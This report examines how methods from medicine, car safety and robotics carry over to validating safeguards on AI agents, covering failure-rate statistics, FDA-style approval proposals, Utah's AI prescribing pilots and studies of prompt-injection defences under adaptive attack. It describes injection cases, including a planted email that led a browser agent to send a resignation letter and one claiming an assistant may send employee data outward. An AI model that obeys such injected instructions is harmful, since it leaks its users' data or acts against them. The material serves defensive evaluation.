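# Where medical, automotive and robotics precedents break down for validating AI agent safeguards

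## What it takes to show that a safeguard works

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account, files or code, and takes many steps towards a goal that a person has set. Unlike a chatbot that only describes flights, an agent can book one, pay for it and write to the hotel. A safeguard is anything meant to stop or limit an agent's harmful actions, such as a filter on what it reads, a rule about which accounts it may access, a prompt that asks the user to approve a payment, or a backup that restores a deleted file. Validation means gathering evidence that a safeguard reduces harm in real use, not only in tests.

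Medicine, the car industry and robotics have been validating safeguards for decades. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for evidence from the US standards agency NIST, includes a question about what fields outside AI and cybersecurity could contribute to assessing agents. The three older fields share a short piece of statistical reasoning, and whether their methods carry over to AI agents depends largely on whether the assumptions behind that reasoning hold for agents.

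### An assistant with the keys to the inbox

Suppose someone has an assistant that reads their email, browses the web, and can send messages, pay bills and delete files. NIST defines such a system as consisting of at least a generative model and "scaffolding", the software around the model that gives it tools. Both parts affect safety. A model that follows a stranger's instruction to transfer money does no damage if the scaffolding contains no payment tool.

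The owner asks the assistant to summarise the unread mail. One message, from a stranger, includes instructions for the assistant to find the owner's tax documents and forward them. This is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, such as a web page or email, in order to redirect the agent. It is possible because the owner's request and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, and the model has no fully reliable way to distinguish which one has authority over it.

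OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a case from the company's own testing of a browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, treated it as authoritative and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

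Criminals have begun to try similar things. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported on a campaign that the security company Barracuda had analysed. Each message carried a password-protected attachment to lure the human and concealed text that could make the assistant present the message as legitimate or urgent in its summary. Common hiding places include comments in the email's code, invisible text and zero-width characters.

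Software can strip out invisible text, but it has a harder time with an email that looks like routine office correspondence. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces one from 2025, a friendly follow-up about "restructuring materials" which mentions in passing that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to retrieve an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing when the user made one particular request. OpenAI thinks filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The company therefore argues for also limiting what a deceived agent can do.

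That leaves a wide choice of safeguards. The developer can train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in emails. The scaffolding can block access to the bank account while the assistant reads mail from strangers, the assistant can ask before it pays, and the file store can keep deleted files for a month. Each of these safeguards needs different evidence. To test a filter, one counts the attacks that get through. An approval prompt also depends on the person answering it, so testing the dialog box alone gives little evidence of what happens when that person is tired and has already clicked "yes" thirty times that day.

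### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine distinguishes efficacy, which is how well a measure works under controlled conditions, from effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary use. The two can differ widely even when the controlled study was done properly.

Surgical checklists are a good example. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) tracked 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries before the hospitals introduced a 19-item checklist, and 3,955 patients afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and complications from 11% to 7%. Hospitals around the world quickly adopted checklists, and Ontario encouraged all its hospitals to use them. *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) examined the results in typical practice, comparing more than 100,000 procedures before adoption with more than 100,000 after it, across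 101 hospitals. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications barely changed. Neither study was a randomised trial, and the Ontario hospitals started from a much lower death rate, so the second result does not refute the first. The Ontario data are compatible with a cut of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a cut close to half.

The car industry's example is the antilock brake, which releases and reapplies the brakes many times a second so that the wheels do not lock and the driver can still steer. Expert drivers on test tracks found that it kept cars stable and shortened stopping distances on many surfaces, especially wet ones. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, then examined US crashes from 1995 to 2007. Antilock brakes had cut crashes of all kinds by 6% in cars and 8% in light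 trucks and vans, but their net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fatal collisions with pedestrians had gone down, while fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road had gone up by 9%. Kahane and Dang wrote that they had no convincing explanation. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, has noted a hypothesis from other studies that people with antilock brakes drive faster. Tests with expert drivers on a track would not have shown such a change in ordinary driving.

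The figure developers most often quote for an agent safeguard is the share of test attacks it stops, which measures efficacy. The owner of the email assistant wants to know about effectiveness, meaning how many fewer leaked documents, wrong payments and lost files there will be over a year of ordinary mail.

### From 300 trials to a failure rate

Medicine, the automotive industry and robotics all use roughly the same method to predict how often a system will fail. They test a sample, count the failures, and project the rate onto future use. Drug trials sample patients, vehicle fleets are tested over many miles, and robot makers trigger an emergency stop repeatedly. They need a rate because risk, as the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines it, depends on both how often harm occurs and how bad it is. A system counts as safe once its risk is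 below a level that society tolerates.

When a test turns up no failures, the true failure rate may still be above zero. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3/*n*. Hanley published this formula, known as the rule of three, in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of it.

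The derivation takes two lines. If each trial fails with probability *p*, then the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, allowing a 5% chance of error, is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The approximation is good once *n* is above 30.

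If the email assistant resists all 300 hostile messages in a test, the rule of three puts its failure rate below 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. (The exact bound is 0.99%.) An assistant that fails on average once in a hundred attacks would still have about a 5% chance of resisting all 300.

If the true rate were at the one per cent limit and one hostile message arrived each day, the chance of at least one successful attack within a year would be about 97%. Safety engineers in other fields work to far stricter targets. The National Academies cite software standards under which critical subsystems reach failure rates below one in a billion. By the rule of three, supporting such a figure by testing alone would take three billion clean trials.

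Surgeons had been making the same mistake on a smaller scale. Eypasch and colleagues examined published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured major blood vessel. They calculated that the true rate of these outcomes could have been as high as 0.4% or 12%, depending on the series.

All this depends on the trials being independent. If the 300 hostile emails are rewordings of one trick, and the model has learned to recognize that trick, the tester has run closer to one trial than to 300.

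### Four conditions

Even with independent trials, the results apply to future use only if the hazard does not react to the safeguard, the product stays the same, future use resembles the test, and people notice and count the harm.

It makes sense to speak of a single failure rate for antilock brakes because wet roads do not adapt to them. Medicine and the car industry cannot always rely on such stability, since bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, thieves learn to defeat locks, and drivers may speed up when their brakes improve. With AI agents, the adaptation can be deliberate and quick. An attacker can send an email, see whether it works, rewrite it and send it again, so a test with a fixed set of attacks can overstate how well a safeguard works. An average over many attacks is also the wrong measure against such an attacker. A safeguard that stops 99% of a mixed collection may fail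 half the time against one particular email, and the attacker will keep sending that email.

The second condition, a stable product, is easy to overlook because it holds so well for a pill: the tablet that a patient takes five years after the trial contains the same molecule. An agent's developer may replace the model within weeks, often for good reasons. When OpenAI's automated attacker found a new class of injections, the company trained a new version of its browser agent against them and rolled it out to all users. The agent presumably became safer, and every earlier test result now described a product that nobody was using. Researchers have given this problem little attention. Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern and found 105 on how agents behave in evaluations and 14 on whether evidence stays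 valid over time. (They counted papers and did not grade them, so this is a measure of attention, not of progress.)

Test conditions must also resemble those of actual use. Engineers in many industries argue for a system's safety in a document called a safety case. The National Academies point out that a safety case succeeds only if the engineers define the operating environment, and that it covers use in conditions similar to those they considered in the design. The email assistant's operating environment has no such boundary. The assistant may encounter hostile text in attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages, a surface that OpenAI calls "effectively unbounded". Its behavior may also vary within a single setting because, as Mirto and colleagues note, chance in the model's output and the availability of tools can lead it down different paths from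 the same starting point.

A count of zero failures is evidence that a safeguard works only if failures would have been counted. Deaths and wrecked cars leave records, and Kahane and Dang could use a census of every fatal crash in the United States. Most of the harm that an email assistant can do is informational, meaning that data are leaked, altered, deleted or made unavailable. This harm can be hard to notice. A copied tax return, for example, stays in its folder unchanged. According to Mascellino, Barracuda did not give the extent of the two-lure phishing campaign it reported. Calculating a rate of harm also requires a count of uses, which is missing too. In 2026, NIST was still asking respondents how anyone could track the volume of agent traffic on the open internet.

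### Accidents and opponents

The first of these conditions marks an old division in engineering between safety, which is protection against accidents, and security, which is protection against opponents. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and the receiver recomputes it and compares the two. This works well against noise but fails against someone who changes the message on purpose, because that person can compute a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key. Even a million successful tests of the checksum over a noisy line would therefore not show that it protects against an opponent.

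The email assistant can cause harm through an accident or a security breach. If the owner asks it to clear out old newsletters and it deletes a folder of contracts, that is an accident. It is a security breach if the assistant deletes the contracts because it followed an attacker's instructions in an email. NIST treats harm from uncompromised models as a separate category, alongside attacks and planted backdoors. In either case, the same backup would restore the owner's folder.

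Agent safeguards need to work against both accidents and attacks, and evidence for one does not transfer to the other. Three hundred ordinary clean-up jobs without a mishap help limit the likely accident rate, roughly as the rule of three describes, but they provide almost no evidence about injected instructions. A test made up only of attacks leaves the accident rate unmeasured. Developers also cannot solve the two problems one at a time, because each affects the other. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that is too trusting has a safety flaw attackers can exploit, that a successful injection is a security failure that can cause unintended harm, and that a patch for one weakness may open another.

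A method from medicine, cars or robotics can fail one of the four conditions and still be useful. For example, a backup restores the contracts even if nobody foresaw the email that led to their deletion, though it doesn't help with a leak. Assessing each borrowed method therefore means asking which condition it relies on and what evidence is left when that condition fails.

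## The proposal to approve AI systems as drugs are approved

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. Since 2023, some researchers and policy institutes have argued for a similar requirement for AI. Under such a requirement, nobody could sell the email assistant until its developer had shown a public body that the filter, the approval prompt and the other safeguards reduce harm.

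*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, usually selling it. A law that only requires firms to report their test results does not qualify, because no decision depends on the report.

Firms first test a candidate drug in animals. Phase I trials then test for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials test safety and efficacy in people with it. The later trials usually assign patients at random to the new drug or a comparison treatment, so that researchers can attribute a difference in outcomes to the drug. The regulator follows the testing on roughly the same schedule as the firm. The firm then compiles the results and manufacturing data into a large dossier, and the regulator approves or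 rejects the drug. After approval, the regulator can still order more trials, inspect factories, collect reports of harm, change the warnings on the label or take the drug off the market.

The regulator's power to veto a drug affects firms long before the regulator uses it. The regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. And since the newest drugs earn the most, even a profitable firm wants to stay on good terms with the regulator, which will judge its next drug.

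Regulators sometimes approve drugs based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. A cancer trial may measure tumour growth instead of survival, and a diabetes trial may measure blood sugar. Experts still argue about how far to trust surrogates. The share of test attacks that an agent safeguard stops is also a surrogate, standing in for the documents and money that people lose. A safeguard that scores well may not reduce those losses, just as antilock brakes did better on the test track than on the road.

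### What supporters want from it

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and prominent critic of the AI industry, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" at a congressional hearing in 2023. It would evaluate large-scale deployment and weigh its risks against its benefits. Two policy institutes have developed the idea in more detail.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) draws on interviews with 20 experts. It compares foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which agents run, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and concludes that the models are at least as complex, more novel and potentially as dangerous. Its main remedy is to move the burden of proof to developers. At present, an outsider who suspects a safeguard is weak has to find the weakness, often without seeing how the system works. Under an approval regime, the developer would have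 to show that the safeguard is strong, and missing evidence would count against the product. The institute wants one approval gate for the foundation model and, in high-risk areas, a second for the application built on it. Regulators would see the safety evidence themselves, with help from outside auditors.

The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, a memo from a meeting of experts on the FDA, the drug industry and AI, argues that drug regulation also produced knowledge. Before the FDA existed, much of the drug industry was opaque. The duty to test made firms pay for research and documentation, the agency turned their filings into public information, and a field of expertise developed around the results. An agent developer under the same duty would have to record which attacks it tried, how often they worked and how often users approved a payment without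 reading the prompt. Regulators and other developers could learn from that record even if the product turned out to be harmless.

AI Now also wants regulators to ask for proof of benefit, which it thinks AI policy has neglected by focusing on harm. This suits safeguards well. If an approval prompt interrupts someone thirty times a day, the developer should be able to say how the user benefits.

AI Now also considers timing important, because firms have most reason to cooperate just before they enter the market, and the FDA's ability to act and its record of success both drop sharply afterwards. Still, AI Now calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor in its memo. It argues that FDA methods translate best to finished applications with a particular use, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general model might do. An agent has features of both. The email assistant is a finished application,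 but its owner can ask it to do almost anything that involves a computer.

### What exactly would the regulator approve?

Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions an industry must meet for approval to work. They had in mind the most advanced models and the catastrophes those might cause. A safeguard on an ordinary agent meets some of these conditions better than those models do, and others worse.

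The proposal does worst on the first condition, that the regulator can identify the product. Drug regulators regulate the molecule even more than the firm. Every patient takes the same molecule, so the regulator can combine results from thousands of them. Carpenter and Ezell point out that further training and the software around an AI model can both change its risks. How well a safeguard on the email assistant works depends on the model, the developer's written instructions, the connected tools and the deployer's settings. Ten optional tools alone allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Most of these presumably behave alike, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones don't. For example, a rule that blocks email to unknown addresses will stop an attacker from getting the owner's tax documents by email, but if someone connects a tool that shares files by link, the attacker can get them that way.

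The regulator could approve one complete configuration, but that approval would cover few of the assistants people use. It could instead approve only the filter, but the owner would then learn little about how many documents will leak. Approving later changes, such as a new model, is a separate problem.

The regulator must also be able to identify the responsible firm. In drug law this is the sponsor, the firm that prepares the dossier, whether or not it discovered the molecule. For an agent, one company may train the model, another may build the assistant, a third may supply the connection to the bank, and an employer may decide which tools its staff can use. As Carpenter and Ezell note, the deployer may make choices that greatly affect risk but lack the expertise, money and inside information to test them. The law could name a sponsor, which looks easy when one company builds and hosts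 the assistant. But if a hobbyist assembles one from a downloadable model, there is no firm to submit a dossier.

The third condition concerns harm, and drug regulators mostly know which harms to look for. For example, many drugs strain the liver. Doctors know how to measure the damage and what it leads to, and trials are often large enough to estimate its frequency. Some harms from advanced AI are easy to name but hard to assign a probability, and there are others no one has thought of. Red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, tends to cover the scenarios the testers can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which assumed a severe enough fall in house prices.

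An ordinary agent is an easier case here than the one they discuss. A wrong payment or a deleted folder is a definite event, and both probably happen often enough to count. If they result from the agent's own mistakes, a trial could estimate their rate much as a drug trial does. If they result from attacks, a trial can still measure the rate, but the result may not stay accurate, because the rate depends on who is attacking at the time and what they have learned about the safeguard.

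Next, the regulator has to be able to see the testing. A clinical trial is hard to hide. The sponsor needs the FDA's permission to study the drug in people, hospitals and funders know about the trial, and statisticians help to plan and register it. An AI developer can test a safeguard privately in an afternoon, and then do it again. Take again the assistant that fails once in a hundred attacks, with its 5% chance of a clean test of 300. If the developer runs twenty such tests, independent of one another, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

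1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

So a developer that publishes only its best result has nearly a two-in-three chance of getting a perfect score to report for a mediocre product. Registering tests before running them would help, provided the regulator could detect unregistered tests.

Medicine does much less well after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those commitments (31%) and submitted eight for FDA review. This record weakens the case for approving AI agents on limited evidence and gathering the rest later.

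Finally, an approval system needs a way to detect firms that develop or sell unapproved products. Insurers do much of this work in medicine, since they generally pay only for listed drugs from licensed prescribers. For the largest AI models, Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators might monitor for the enormous computing power that training requires. But a deployer can remove a safeguard without any training, by editing the instructions or switching off a prompt, and a regulator monitoring data centres would not detect the change. AI Now regards doctors and insurers as a second line of defence, because they can refuse a drug that the FDA approved too easily. Banks might play a similar role by refusing connections from unapproved assistants.

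None of this is permanent, and Carpenter and Ezell say they have not proved approval impossible. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them after they had gone on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came only in 1962, after pharmacology and statistics had improved enough to make this practical. AI regulators could likewise start with registration and reporting and learn from the results. Carpenter and Ezell caution that gradual learning works badly if the worst harm comes early and is hard to escape. That objection seems stronger for the catastrophes they discuss than for an email assistant.

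### Acne cream in Utah

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah of an AI system that prescribes acne treatments. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates an industry can together relax a state rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule should change. This falls short of FDA approval, and the contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), says the state does not endorse the product. But the pilot does have a protocol that the state agreed to beforehand, evidence that accumulates in stages, and officials who can stop it.

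According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay $4.99 for a subscription, enter basic health information and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The system analyses the pictures and recommends a treatment. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the supervision loosens:

| Stage | Patients | What the physician does |
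|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approves each prescription before it goes out |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the system has issued them |
| 3 | The rest of the year | Reviews a sample every week |

If none of the 100 patients suffers a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. Five hundred clean cases in the second stage would lower that limit to 0.6%. Such evidence would be too weak to let an agent make bank transfers, but it is defensible here because the system treats only adults with mild or moderate acne and prescribes only drugs that go on the skin, so a typical mistake means irritation or acne that does not clear up. Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

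The second stage makes sense for the same reason. A physician who reads the day's prescriptions in the evening can correct a bad one before the patient has used much of the cream. Patients also check in weekly, and those who are not improving go to a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the state's general rule that the more serious a harm is and the harder it is to undo, the less willing the office is to test the product.

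The short drug list makes agreement easier to measure. Nolla's system can only select from treatment pathways approved in advance, so physicians checking it have a narrow question to answer and can be expected to answer it in comparable ways. Utah's clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a set rate of agreement between the AI and the clinicians checking it before supervision loosens. Nolla reports that clinicians accepted more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is another surrogate for patient outcomes, since a patient can fail to improve on a cream that every dermatologist would have chosen. It also has a ceiling, because clinicians do not always agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reported that in an earlier pilot of Doctronic's AI, which renews existing prescriptions, clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed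 with each other.

That earlier pilot may offer the most useful lesson for agents, which is to count experience separately for each kind of task. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (Aaron and Robertson, 2026) notes that Doctronic's software was due to cover almost 200 drugs, from statins to antidepressants and drugs against blood clots. At first, the pilot could move to lighter supervision once the system had handled 250 prescriptions in total. Nearly all of these could have been for a few common drugs with which mistakes do little harm. The state later changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medications, and removed two drugs from the list. Someone staging the release of an email assistant could count in the same way, so that a thousand uneventful calendar entries would not qualify the assistant to send money.

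Some doctors do not accept that the supervision is adequate. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the letter strongly recommended suspending it. The state continued the pilot and now takes new proposals to a working group of the board. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

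Utah is now trying to turn the pilots into general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft from November 24, 2026, under which a review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. Nolla's first stage meets that definition, but its second does not, because the physician reads the day's prescriptions afterward. The draft still allows a system to act before a provider reviews its output if the system follows an approved written protocol.

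### Could a general agent have the same stages?

A narrow agent could be checked in stages. Suppose a shop's agent handles returns and can issue a refund up to a fixed amount, send a replacement or pass the customer to an employee. Staff could approve the first 100 decisions, review the next 500 in evening batches and sample the rest. They would recognize a wrong refund, and the shop could absorb the loss. For the agent's unintentional mistakes, this seems to me about as good as the Utah arrangement.

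Customers have more reason to deceive a refund agent than patients have to deceive the AI in Utah's prescribing pilots. Few people would deceive a system to get acne cream, and the pilots exclude controlled substances, the drugs that people would most want to get by deception. Once a customer discovers a sentence that gets the agent to grant a refund and posts it online, the next hundred cases will look nothing like the first 600, and the agent will handle them under its lightest supervision.

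The email assistant lacks most of what makes the Utah stages work. It can write any sentence to any address, so reviewers have no short list to check it against, and they may need to know the owner's business to judge whether a message was appropriate. Reviewing its actions in the evening would catch a wrongly deleted folder in time to restore it from a backup, but an attacker would already have a leaked tax return. Reviewing only a sample is weaker still. If one of a week's 1,000 actions is bad, someone who reads a random 50 has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing it.

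The developer could still release the assistant's powers in stages. At first it might only draft messages, later send them to people the owner already writes to, and get access to payments last, if at all. Each step would need evidence of how the assistant behaves under attack as well as in ordinary use.

### Cost, delay and the power to refuse

Approval is expensive, which favours large companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes this and proposes lighter requirements and practical support for small firms with few users. This proposal makes sense for limiting total harm, which grows with the number of users. It does less to protect the individual customer of a small firm, whose assistant may have the same access to a bank account as a large company's.

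Utah gives some idea of the burden even for narrow products. Most applicants go through several rounds of revisions, each agreement covers one company and one product, and in a presentation to the Medical Board the state asked for help with about 40 new proposals. But Nolla's patients are getting prescriptions while the state gathers its evidence. Staged release partly answers the complaint about delay, at least where early mistakes do little harm. The time spent on evidence may not be wasted either. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, argues in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026) that the biggest obstacle for AI in healthcare is less policy than a lack of proof that the tools work.

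The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected in 2026 mainly to the power a veto gives officials. It expects companies to capture the regulator, or politicians to use it against firms they dislike, and considers FDA-style approval a poor fit for such fast-moving technology. It cites the US government's use of export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, even those living in the United States, and Anthropic found the order so hard to enforce that it shut the model down for weeks. Cato complains that outsiders didn't know what had made the model too dangerous, or what would make it safe enough.

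As Cato partly admits, this example also supports formal approval. A formal process like the FDA's has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and it offers due process and some predictability. Cato found all of these missing from the government's informal vetting. Cato wants Congress to set narrow limits by law. Supporters of approval also worry about regulatory capture. AI Now points out that industry fees pay for the FDA's reviews and that the agency must regularly account for its budget to the companies paying them, which gives the industry leverage.

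Waiting for approval of a patch would also leave an assistant's owner open to an attack that criminals may already know, whereas a patient waiting for a new drug goes without a benefit. If OpenAI had needed approval for the version of its browser agent that it retrained against new injections, users would have kept the weaker version while officials reviewed the application. A regulator could avoid much of this problem by requiring approval when an agent gains a new power, such as making payments, and letting developers repair the safeguards on its existing powers without waiting.

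## Defences against injected instructions, tested again with attackers who adapt

Whether a regulator approves the email assistant or its developer releases it in stages, someone has to decide how much to trust a test score. For prompt injection, that score is usually the attack success rate, the share of test scenarios in which an attack makes the agent do what the attacker wants.

Most published scores come from static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the safeguard under test. A popular example is AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that gives an agent ordinary errands in simulated banking, travel, office and chat services and plants hand-written injections in the material it reads. An adaptive attacker observes how a safeguard responds and changes the attack accordingly, so a 1% attack success rate on a static test shows only that the safeguard stops most of the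 attacks already known when the test was compiled.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 published defences and attacked them again, this time adapting the attack to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so employees of three rival developers put their names to the result. Two of the defences protect only against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The other ten protect against prompt injection:

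| Defence | How it works | Attack success with an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate model screens the text | Above 90% for each |
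| PIGuard | A separate model screens the text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. On AgentDojo's static attacks, for example, the rate was 2% against MetaSecAlign and as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. The two jailbreak defences did no better than the rest against adaptive attacks, which succeeded 98% and 100% of the time.

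A rate of 96% here means that the attackers eventually found something that worked in 96% of the scenarios, not that 96 of every 100 hostile emails would succeed. The team deliberately gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, regardless of expense. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because each defence went through roughly the test its own inventors had used.

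Still, the gap between 2% and 96% is far too large for such details to explain. Nasr and colleagues attribute it to the static tests. In most of machine learning, a model that has partly memorised its training examples still does reasonably well on new ones because they resemble the old, but an attacker looks for examples that differ from those the model was trained on.

Human attackers collectively did better than the automated search. The team ran a competition with more than 500 participants, and on a selected set of scenarios the humans collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. A developer who replaces a static test with an automated adaptive one therefore gets a much better estimate of a defence's strength, but probably still an optimistic one.

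### Measurements from 2026

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, measured the gap with an automated attacker that was weaker and perhaps more realistic. It had no information about which defence was running or what the user would ask. Its only feedback was whether its attempts succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve them. The researchers tested it on ten defences, five models and six sets of tasks, covering banking, chat, travel, coding, shopping and everyday errands.

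In simulated banking, chat and travel tasks run with GPT-4o-mini, an older and small OpenAI model, the filter PIGuard stopped every static attack, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Switching from static to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 7.2% to 15.4% against the filter ProtectAI, and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. With no defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still gave useful protection, cutting their success rate by nearly half.

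On Claude-Haiku-4.5, the static attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time with no defence in place. Even a defence that did nothing would therefore have scored almost perfectly on that model. As in a drug trial, the result means little without a control, which here is the same model without the defence.

A safeguard can also achieve a low attack success rate by making the agent less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, with no attack present, by a quarter to a half on every model. Rules enforced outside the model, which limit what an agent may do regardless of what it has read, resisted attacks best overall, but often reduced task completion by a similar amount. One of them, DRIFT, kept the success rate of adaptive attacks to 9.0% or less on the three main models, but the share of ordinary tasks completed on Claude-Haiku-4.5 fell from 70.2%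 to 45.6%.

The way users phrase their requests also matters. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left open. "Change my address to 1234 Maple Street" specifies the action and all its details. "Pay the bill in this file" leaves the amount and the payee to the file, and "do everything on my to-do list" leaves the action itself to the list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of those that left the action open. This is plausibly because a safeguard has trouble spotting an unwanted action when the user never said which actions were wanted. People get an assistant so that they can make open requests such as "deal with my unread mail", so a test made up mostly of precise requests would underestimate their risk.

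*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven existing defences on two small open models. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the strongest attack on each defence, averaged across the defences, rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points.

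Some of the rise could come from the choice of cases. The static test had 420 cases. The adaptive test had only 40, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, and the undefended model was already vulnerable in all 40. The undefended model's results give a rough check. Averaged over all the attacks instead of the worst ones, the attack success rate against undefended Qwen3-4B was 33.3% in the static test and 32.1% in the adaptive test, so the change of test made little difference. With PIGuard, the average rose from 3.3% to 33.8%, which means that PIGuard removed about nine tenths of the risk in the static test and none in the adaptive test.

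PIGuard appears in all three studies, which makes it a useful example of how much a score depends on the circumstances:

| Study | Model | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5% | 18.8% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3.3% | 33.8% |

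The retest by Nasr and colleagues adds a fifth adaptive figure, 71%. The adaptive scores now range from 4.6% to 71%, depending on the model, the tasks and the strength of the attacker. The static scores all lie within a few points of each other, but that agreement isn't good evidence that the filter is reliable. The studies also differ on how much the filter interferes with ordinary tasks. He and colleagues found that agents using Qwen3-4B completed about as many with PIGuard as without it, whereas Ma and colleagues found that agents completed far fewer with it on every model they tried.

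A drug trial can report one effect for a defined group of patients, and that effect should roughly hold for similar patients elsewhere. A figure for how well a safeguard resists attack has to come with a description of the attacker, including how many attempts they had and what they could observe.

### A hundred attempts at one per cent

Suppose that a hostile email has a 1% chance of getting past the assistant's safeguards and that every attempt is independent of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds is

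1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a defence fails on exactly 1% of malicious emails, an attacker has a 50% chance of at least one success after 69 emails and a 95% chance after 299. A tester needs about the same number of trials, 300 without a failure, to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% (the rule of three).

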